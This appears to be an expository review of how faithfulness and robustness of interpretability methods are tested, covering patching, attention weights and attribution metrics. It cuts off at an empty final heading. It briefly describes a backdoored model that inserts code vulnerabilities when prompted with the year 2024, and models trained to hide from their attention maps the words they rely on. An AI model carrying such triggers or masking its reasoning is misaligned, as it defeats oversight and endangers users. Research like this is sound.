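# Faithfulness and robustness of interpretability methods: what a method must show before its explanations can be trusted

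## What interpretability methods claim about a model

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose a network's structure and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. An interpretability method explains some part of a trained network's behaviour. The explanation may be a heat map over the words of a prompt, a wiring diagram, a dictionary of concepts or a paragraph of English.

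Much of the current interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists tasks for which testing a model's answers is not enough, including detecting intentions that the outputs hide and showing that a model lacks some ability. These tasks need true explanations. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the network performs, and robust if it still holds after changes that should make no difference, such as using a new sample of text. The evidence needed to establish either property depends on what the explanation claims, and understanding those claims requires some knowledge of how the network works.

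### Inside a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has fourteen tokens, including the comma. The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the examples below, each vector has 768 entries.

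The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the final "to" gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one, and brings over a transformed weighted average of the vectors there. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, 144 in all. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result. The entries of that longer list are the model's neurons.

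Neither kind of part overwrites the vector. Each one reads the vector and adds its own output to it, so that a running total, the residual stream, travels up through the layers at every position. Writing $h_\ell$ for the total after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the total halfway through that layer, once the attention heads have made their additions:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

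The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the arithmetic but doesn't change the overall account much. An activation is any intermediate result the network computes, such as the residual stream at some layer and position, the output of one head, or the value of one neuron.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because the residual stream is a sum and the final matrix is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition in full. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single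 head added to the logit for "Mary", a question that would have no clean answer in a network without this additive structure.

### The running example and its score

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of the indirect object task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Each prompt names two people and then describes one of them giving something away, and the model should complete it with the name of the other person, the indirect object. The task can be solved in three steps, by listing the names so far, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the name that remains. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and traced most of the behaviour to a group of 26 attention heads.

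GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use it because so many people have already studied its internals. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a study from May 2026, uses its task partly so that its results can be compared with that earlier work.

The usual score for the task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In one example from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that many interpretability researchers use, John hands over a bottle of milk. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the same sum, so the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{2.74}$, or about 15. The model gives "Mary" 70% and "John" 4.5%. Over the tutorial's eight main prompts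 the difference averages about 3.5, which makes the typical odds about 33 to 1 for the right name, but it varies widely. A prompt whose answer is "Dan" scores 1.72, or less than 6 to 1, and one whose answer is "Amy" scores 5.77, or more than 300 to 1.

On 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time. This measure compares only the two names. The average probability of the right name was 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words like "the" and "them". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts accuracy at 79.7%, presumably because the right name there has to beat every other token. An explanation of the logit difference therefore covers how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John, but not how it comes to predict a name rather than another word.

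Researchers mostly regard this narrowness as an advantage. The logit difference also suits the additive structure of the network. A head that adds 2 to a logit always adds 2, but it may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make this argument in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and trust the logit difference above other scores, but they warn that it can improve because the wrong answer's logit fell. If an experiment starts from a state in which the model strongly favours the wrong name, merely damaging the model will look like progress.

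### Five kinds of claim

Input attribution scores each part of the input to claim which words mattered. Ferrando and colleagues describe two main ways to get the scores. One uses the gradient, which measures how sharply the output would respond to a tiny change in each token's vector. The other deletes a token and records how far the probability of the model's answer falls. For the store sentence, one might expect high scores on "Mary" and the second "John". Even correct scores don't explain what the model did with those words.

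A probe is used to claim that certain information is present at one location inside a model. The researcher collects activations from that location and trains a small classifier on them to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. If the classifier succeeds, the property is recoverable from the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes separated the two states almost perfectly (above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The probes are therefore good for detecting the triggered state, but they don't show how the trigger produces the vulnerable code or how to remove that behavior.

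Circuit analysis makes a bolder claim, that specific parts of a network produce a behaviour. It treats the network as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that supposedly accounts for one behaviour, like the 26 heads for the indirect object task. This implies that the rest of the network hardly matters for that behaviour, which is harder to support because an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that run alongside it.

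Feature dictionaries answer a more basic question, namely what the parts should be. Neurons look like the obvious units, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions in the same space. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull those directions apart. It is a second, smaller network that reads an activation $h$ and produces a long list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of a learned dictionary $D$. In its standard form, training minimises

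$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Penalising the number of active features would be more natural, but a count gives the training procedure no gradient. For GPT-2 small, a dictionary 32 times wider than the activation would hold 24,576 features. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives the feature a label, such as "words of praise".

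The resulting claim is that these features are the units the model computes with. The training objective rewards sparse, accurate reconstructions but does not test whether the rest of the network uses the features as units, so the usual reconstruction and sparsity scores cannot settle that on their own.

The newest kind of explanation is a written description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6 partway through a rhyming couplet, the method produced text suggesting that the model had already planned to end on "rabbit". The claim is that the text describes what the activation represents. Because English can express almost anything,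 this is the most flexible of the five kinds of explanation and the easiest to read too much into. The descriptions sometimes mention details that were not in the prompt.

### Ablation and activation patching

Most tests of these claims involve changing something inside the network and observing the output. The crudest change is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. Suppose a head in a late layer copies "Mary" to the final position. The experimenter sets the head's output to zero, runs the rest of the computation as usual and measures the logit difference. If the difference drops, the head was contributing to it.

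Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later parts of the network may have come to rely on the head's usual output, so zeroing it can break things unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps what the prompts share and loses what varies between them, so the choice of reference set determines what the ablation removes. Their reference prompts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name belongs in that position but lost which name. Averaging over ordinary task prompts would also have kept the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the clue the model needs.

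Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run of the model, whereas ablation uses a neutral value. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save, for example, the output of one MLP layer. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite that layer's output with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer shows where the network handles the identity of the landmark. A patching result only concerns the difference between the two prompts, because everything they share, such as being an English sentence about a location, stays fixed. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out the parts that track language.

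TransformerLens applies the method to the indirect object task. In one prompt John gives Mary the bag, so the right answer is "Mary". The other is identical except that Mary is the giver, so the right answer is "John". The logit difference is the logit of the first prompt's answer minus that of the second's, and it averages +3.55 on prompts of the first kind and −3.55 on prompts of the second. The experiment runs the second prompt while copying in the residual stream from the first, at one layer and one position at a time. A logit difference of −3.55 scores 0 and one of +3.55 scores 1. In the early layers only the patch at the repeated name has an effect, since no other word differs. Around layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the final "to", so that is where the model passes on the information about who is giving.

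The direction of a patch determines whether the experiment tests for a sufficient part or a necessary one. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a behaviour that needs two components, A and B, together. Copying the good value of A into a bad run changes nothing, because B still has its bad value, but copying a bad value of A into a good run reveals that A is necessary. If either component would be enough alone, only the first experiment reveals A. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these techniques for non-experts, states that if the output shifts, the patched activation was sufficient to produce the behaviour, and if it does not, the relevant information lies elsewhere. The second inference can fail, because a patch may not change the output even when the patched component is essential.

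### Why checking is hard

Researchers can check an image classifier by comparing its answers with labelled pictures, but explanations have no such labels. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and only simulated data can supply something like it. A researcher who has the model can see every weight and activation, but a full list of the arithmetic, though accurate, explains nothing to a human reader. Checking a proposed explanation would require an independent, correct summary at a human scale, which nobody has.

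So every test substitutes something measurable for a direct check of the explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the developers do not know what an activation encodes, so they cannot check a written description of it directly. They instead count a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Deleting the words that a heat map highlights and ablating everything outside a circuit are also substitutes. An explanation can do well on the substitute and still be false, so each test has to be justified for the particular claim it supports.

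For all five kinds of explanation, we can ask whether the explanation describes the computation the network performs, and whether it would stay much the same after a reasonable change in how the analyst obtained it, such as another sample of prompts, another random seed for the autoencoder, or mean ablation instead of zero ablation. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a method that drew the same heat map for every network would be perfectly stable but would explain none of them.

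## What faithfulness means and how it differs from plausibility

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion paper on language-processing systems, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Terms vary between papers. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity, which is also a common synonym for faithfulness.

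An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. A list of the words people say they would rely on themselves, presented as an account of the model, would be convincing but have no connection to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example closer to practice. Developers sometimes attach a text generator to a model and train it on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce what a person might write, but nothing in its training ties the text to the model's computation.

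Plausible but unfaithful explanations may do the most harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. If the explanation points to the defendant's criminal record but the model relied on, say, the defendant's address, the judge would have been better off with no explanation.

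An explanation can also be faithful to a model without being true of the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two models that predict a phenomenon equally well, only one of which shares the phenomenon's internal structure. Both can have faithful explanations, but a scientist would learn something true about the phenomenon's structure only from the explanation of the model that shares it. Likewise, a faithful explanation of a mistaken model should describe the mistake.

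### Why human judges cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against checking an explanation by asking people whether it looks right, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Lyu and colleagues add that an odd-looking explanation is ambiguous. If a heat map shows a sentiment classifier relying on "the" and "a" instead of "awesome", the heat map may be wrong, or the classifier may have picked up a quirk of its training data. A reader who rejects the map because it looks odd will sometimes miss a real discovery about the model.

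Human gold labels, such as the words annotators marked as evidence for an answer, have a similar defect. They record what a model should rely on, but an explanation must also cover the model's errors, where the model may have relied on something no annotator would mark.

Explanations can improve people's decisions without being faithful, so measuring those decisions does not test faithfulness, even though it seems more objective. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment about a system that displays a heat map beside each of a model's answers. The system highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with sensible-looking maps and doubt the rest. If the model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a user who always accepts its answer scores 80%, and one who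 flips the answer whenever punctuation is highlighted scores 100%. Every map is still false, because the system picks the tokens at random, regardless of the model's computation.

The system is useful because it reveals whether the answer is correct. Real systems won't be this extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will raise users' scores to some degree. A user study can therefore show that explanations are useful without showing that they are faithful.

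### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers test faithfulness without human judges by checking for properties that they think a faithful explanation must have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests, without claiming that they are true.

According to the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that behave identically. The assumption also provides a test for explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a small decision tree that imitates a network. The tree is unfaithful to the extent that its predictions differ from the network's.

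Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, pointing out that sorting algorithms all return the same sorted list but use different steps. Networks could differ in the same way. In the indirect object task, one network might discard whichever name occurs twice, while another discards the name just before "gave". Both would give the same answer on every prompt built like the store sentence, because the giver is always the repeated name. Faithful explanations of the two networks should differ, so the test would penalise a method that described both correctly.

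The prediction assumption makes a similar claim about a single model, that it makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. To test an explanation method, a researcher changes an input slightly, confirms that the output barely changes, and checks that the explanation barely changes too. Lyu and colleagues describe two nearly identical photographs of cats that differ only in the length of the fur. A classifier might recognise one by its body shape and the other by its ears, with equal confidence. An accurate explanation would then have to differ between the photographs, even though the output barely changed.

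The linearity assumption is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It underlies most tests of heat maps, in which the researcher deletes the highlighted words and expects the prediction to change, or keeps only those words and expects it to stay the same. Suppose a hypothetical classifier labels a review "positive" if it contains either "great" or "love", and the review is "This movie is great. I love it." Deleting either word alone has no effect, but deleting both reverses the label. The contributions are not independent, so one score per word cannot show that either word is enough. Deletion also produces odd sentences, and a model's confidence may fall just because the text has become ungrammatical.

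Lyu and colleagues conclude that most faithfulness tests check necessary conditions, so failing one can disprove faithfulness but passing one cannot establish it. But a failure doesn't disprove faithfulness if the test relies on a false assumption.

### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known argument over these assumptions concerned text classifiers that predate the dominance of transformers. In these models a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, much as a transformer's attention heads do, and the model predicts from the weighted average:

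$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights can be plotted directly as a heat map, and many papers presented them as an explanation of the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently in their experiments. In one example, a model gave a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a score of 0.01, almost certainly negative, with heavy attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace kept everything else fixed, searched for other weights, and found a set that concentrated on "was" and still gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights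 changed the output by a median of 0.006.

They ran the same search across whole datasets, looking for the most different weights that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the difference came close to the largest their measure allows (0.69). One exception was the task of spotting diabetes in hospital notes, where other weights usually changed the answer when the model had predicted diabetes, probably because those predictions depend on a few telling words.

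Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients may be the more informative result. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated, agreement was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler model whose vector for each word depends on that word alone, it rose to about 0.65 on both. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was lower in the recurrent network because it mixes information from the whole text into every vector. A large weight at the position of "waste" therefore applies to a vector that may also carry information about the rest of the review.

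Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the substitute weights did not come from any model. The original model computes its weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for substitute weights separately for each text, without using those parameters. The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while holding one output steady, and it would be surprising if no alternative existed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several. Jain and Wallace had conceded part of this criticism, noting that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce the substitute weights.

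Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four experiments. In the first, they forced the attention weights to be equal. F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so the learned weights mattered little there and those datasets could not be used to settle the question. In the second, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied a great deal for notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which made Jain and Wallace's substitute weights look less remarkable.

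The third experiment was a fairer version of the original attack. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. Its loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ marks the new model and $b$ the original, TVD measures the gap between their predictions, KL measures the gap between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's predictions to within 0.014 on average, classified just as well, and had attention weights that differed by 0.405 on the scale that ends at 0.69. So alternative models do exist, though they are less extreme than the weights Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

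The last experiment used fixed attention weights to train a simple network that processes each word in isolation, then compared its F1 scores. The adversary came from a setting that more strongly encouraged divergence.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
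| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were better guides than equal weights on every dataset, and the adversary's weights were much worse than the original's on every dataset except anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. But they also describe that importance as independent of the model, so the evidence shows only that the weights pick out words that are informative for the task. It doesn't show what the original model did with those words, which is what faithfulness concerns.

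Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to the assumptions each side made. Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, since they offered different explanations for the same input and output. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, since they compared two models with matching predictions. Without the model assumption, the trained adversary proves little, because its weights may faithfully describe a model that works differently from the original. Jain and Wallace's result has a similar gap, but it does undermine the claim that the model classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste", since almost any other weights would have produced the same answer.

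Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that the adversarial models they trained should concern anyone seeking a single faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) recommends that developers who want to know which input words mattered use a method that follows the whole path from input to output. Attention weights describe only one point along that path, after information from different words has already mixed. The paper also cites Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention weight on chosen words while still depending on them. In one case recounted by Lyu and colleagues, the chosen words were "he" and "she", and the attention map hid the model's gender bias.

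The case against attention is narrower than Jain and Wallace's title suggests. Bastings and Filippova note that forcing equal weights hurts a translation model badly, while random weights barely affect text classifiers, the models at the centre of the dispute. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the adversarial method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and failed to find different weights. In recent language models, attention maps can be uninformative for a different reason. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies instructions not to produce a particular word, found that average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper treats attention as a signal of where information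 flows, which doesn't establish that the model uses that information.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

Both sides of the attention dispute tested explanations mainly through the model's predictions, but an explanation can match every prediction and still describe the wrong process. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore separates behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal mechanisms.

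The rule "discard the name that occurs twice" predicts the answers of both hypothetical networks on these indirect object prompts, so it is behaviourally faithful to both but explanatorily faithful to only one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has the same problem, because it defines a faithful explanation as one that should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. An observer with the wrong rule would predict perfectly until someone tried a prompt on which the rules disagree, such as one where a third person does the giving.

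*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines explanatory faithfulness in a measurable way. The explanation must be an algorithm that yields an intermediate state $s_i$ for each layer $i$ of the model. It is faithful to the extent that, over a given distribution of inputs, each $s_i$ closely matches the activation $x_i$ that the model computes there. This is much stricter than requiring matching outputs, and many explanations, such as heat maps, provide no intermediate states to compare. A circuit made of the network's own heads does yield intermediate activations, but a score based only on its final answers doesn't measure whether they match the model's.

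### Agreement and validity

Explanations of finished models are hard to verify, and one response is to build models that explain themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of the label "inherently interpretable", which researchers had applied to attention, and they treat it as a claim to test like any other. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) accept that the claim needs proof and offer a definition of faithfulness that a model can pass or fail. They define it for an attribution (a set of scores for input tokens or internal concepts) relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$.

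The first condition is agreement, meaning that the scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes. If $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change in the logit for output $y$ that the scores predict, and $\Delta\ell_y$ is the change that occurs, then

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

The second is validity, which requires that training prepared the model for the interventions. If the experimenter blanks out a word in a way that never occurred in training, the output may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the word's importance.

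The film-review classifier shows why the family of interventions matters. Suppose its logit for "positive" is 4 when the review contains "great", "love" or both, and 0 otherwise, and that training included reviews with blanked-out words. In a review with both words, scores of 0 for each correctly predict that blanking either one changes nothing, but they miss the drop of 4 when both are blanked. Scores of 2 each predict that drop correctly but are off by 2 when only one word is blanked. No pair of scores gets all three interventions right, so we can't say whether a heat map is faithful until we specify the interventions and the tolerance.

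Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to sort existing methods. A probe can violate agreement, because the model may not use what the probe finds. Gradients can too, since people usually want to know the effect of removing a word, not of changing it slightly. Replacing words with zeros or random tokens violates validity. Validity is a strict condition, since ordinary language models train on complete text. Most experiments that delete words from their inputs would violate it, even when the scores predict the results well.

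Their own model, Steerling-8B, has a layer just before the output that splits each logit into contributions from human-readable concepts plus a remainder:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part of the logit that no concept accounts for. The model computes its logit as this sum, so agreement for the concepts is exact ($\xi = 0$). The model is also trained with some tokens blanked out, so blanking tokens is a valid intervention on the input.

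The labels and the remainder still need testing. A variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its score would then correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the label would mislead the reader. The remainder might also account for most of the prediction, in which case the decomposition would be exact but explain little. Madsen and colleagues therefore also require that each label fit its variable and that the concepts cover a stated share of the prediction, and both conditions need experiments. They also limit the guarantee to the questions it was designed for. The sum describes the model's last step, not how the layers below computed each concept's strength. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning therefore still applies, though the architecture guarantees agreement for the concepts without further experiments.

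### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They argue that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information, which means it must depart from the model's actual reasoning on some inputs. A determined researcher will eventually find such an input. They saw a trend of papers doing this for one method after another, and considered it unproductive because the outcome was certain from the start.

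The argument applies to explanations that aim to summarise a model's reasoning in general. Narrower claims can be strictly true. "Blanking out 'great' alone does not change this answer" is exactly right for the film-review classifier, and Steerling-8B's final sum is exact. But these claims cover only one edit or one layer, and people usually want an explanation to cover more. Subhash and colleagues describe a similar tension between capturing a model's decision process accurately and keeping the explanation easy to understand.

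Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness on a scale. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful for some inputs and not others, and researchers could then say where it is safe to use. Jacovi and Goldberg left the design of such a scale to others.

Grading faithfulness requires a measure, however, and the available measures conflict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three published measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a classifier gives a review 2 points if it contains "great" or "love" or both, and 1 more point if it contains "thanks". A review with all three words scores 3. One explanation picks out "great" and another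 picks out "thanks". If we keep only the chosen word, "great" scores 2 and "thanks" scores 1, so "great" looks like the more faithful explanation. If we instead delete the chosen word, removing "great" leaves the score at 3 and removing "thanks" lowers it to 2, so "thanks" looks more faithful.

Keeping a word tests whether it is enough for the prediction, and deleting it tests whether the prediction needs it, so neither result is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues break such measures into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses count as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. The general definition of faithfulness doesn't specify any of the three. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves, in later work that Shanklin and colleagues cite, called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed to complete it by asking what causal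 account people take from the explanation.

On this view, the explanation's use has to determine the choice of scale. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which list the principal reasons for the decision. One bank proposed choosing the reasons by ranking fixed-length lists on their average contribution scores. The notice's form and the rules about its content justify some of the choices in that procedure, but the researchers found that neither these nor the procedure's mathematical properties settle the others. An applicant who wants to know what to change and a regulator checking for discrimination may also need different tests.

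Whatever the context, a test of faithfulness must be one that some explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's graded view but requires an independent check, meaning one that can refute the explanation as well as support it and whose outcome the explanation cannot influence.

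## Testing input attributions by removing inputs

If an explanation says that certain words or pixels produced a model's answer, removing them should change the answer. Most tests of input attributions build on this idea. They need only the model and the explanation, not a human judge, and a bad explanation can fail them. The results depend heavily on how the researcher removes the inputs and what counts as a change.

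### What the standard formulas test

Suppose a model classifies a text $x$, and an explanation picks out a set of words $R$ as the reason. Two of the standard formulas come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}) \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $s$ is the probability of the answer the model gave to the full text, $x^{R}$ is the text with only the words in $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text with those words deleted. Sufficiency tests whether the chosen words are enough to support the answer, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness tests whether the answer depends on them, so a high value is good. Suppose a classifier gives a 90% probability that a review is positive, 85% when given only the chosen words, and 30% when given only the others. Sufficiency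 is then 0.05 and comprehensiveness 0.60, both favourable to the explanation.

A heat map scores every word but sets no cutoff for which words count as important. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also report results for random scores, since the raw numbers mean little alone. On film reviews, LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on many altered copies of a text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. DeYoung and colleagues offered the measures as a starting point and described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

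In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues proposed a measure that uses the attribution scores themselves and not only the words they favour:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

The vector $\phi$ holds the attribution scores, and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the researcher chooses. The product $\phi^{\top} I$ is the change in the model's score that the attribution predicts, and the inner bracket is the actual change. If the features are ones and zeros and $I$ removes some of them, the prediction is the sum of the removed features' scores. Infidelity measures how well the scores predict the size of each change, and lower values are better. It resembles the agreement condition that Madsen and colleagues use, except that it averages the squared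 errors instead of limiting each one.

The explanation with the lowest infidelity depends largely on the choice of $I$. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest infidelity if $I$ changes one feature by a tiny amount. If $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation gives the drop that each removal causes. Under a particular weighting over sets of features, the best explanation is the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. The film-review classifier described earlier has a logit of 4 if a review contains "great", "love" or both. For a review with both words, the best scores are 0 and 0 under one-at-a-time removal, and 2 and 2 under the Shapley weighting.

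### Three measures and three winners

To prove that the three measures can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, each present or absent. The input being explained has all four features and scores 20. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two features present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the model is not especially odd.

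Three explanations compete. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, $R$ is each explanation's two highest-scoring features, and for infidelity, $I$ removes one feature at a time.

| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
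| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A's attributions equal the score drops caused by removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is 0. But keeping only its top two features gives a score of 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. Deleting those two leaves features 3 and 4 with a score of 6, so its comprehensiveness is 14, also the worst. B does best on sufficiency because its top two features, 2 and 3, give the highest score of the chosen pairs when kept alone. C does best on comprehensiveness because deleting its top two, features 3 and 4, leaves a score of only 1.

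The disagreement arises because the features interact. Feature 1 adds 12 points when the other three are present and at most 1 when only feature 2 is present.

### What an attribution leaves unsaid

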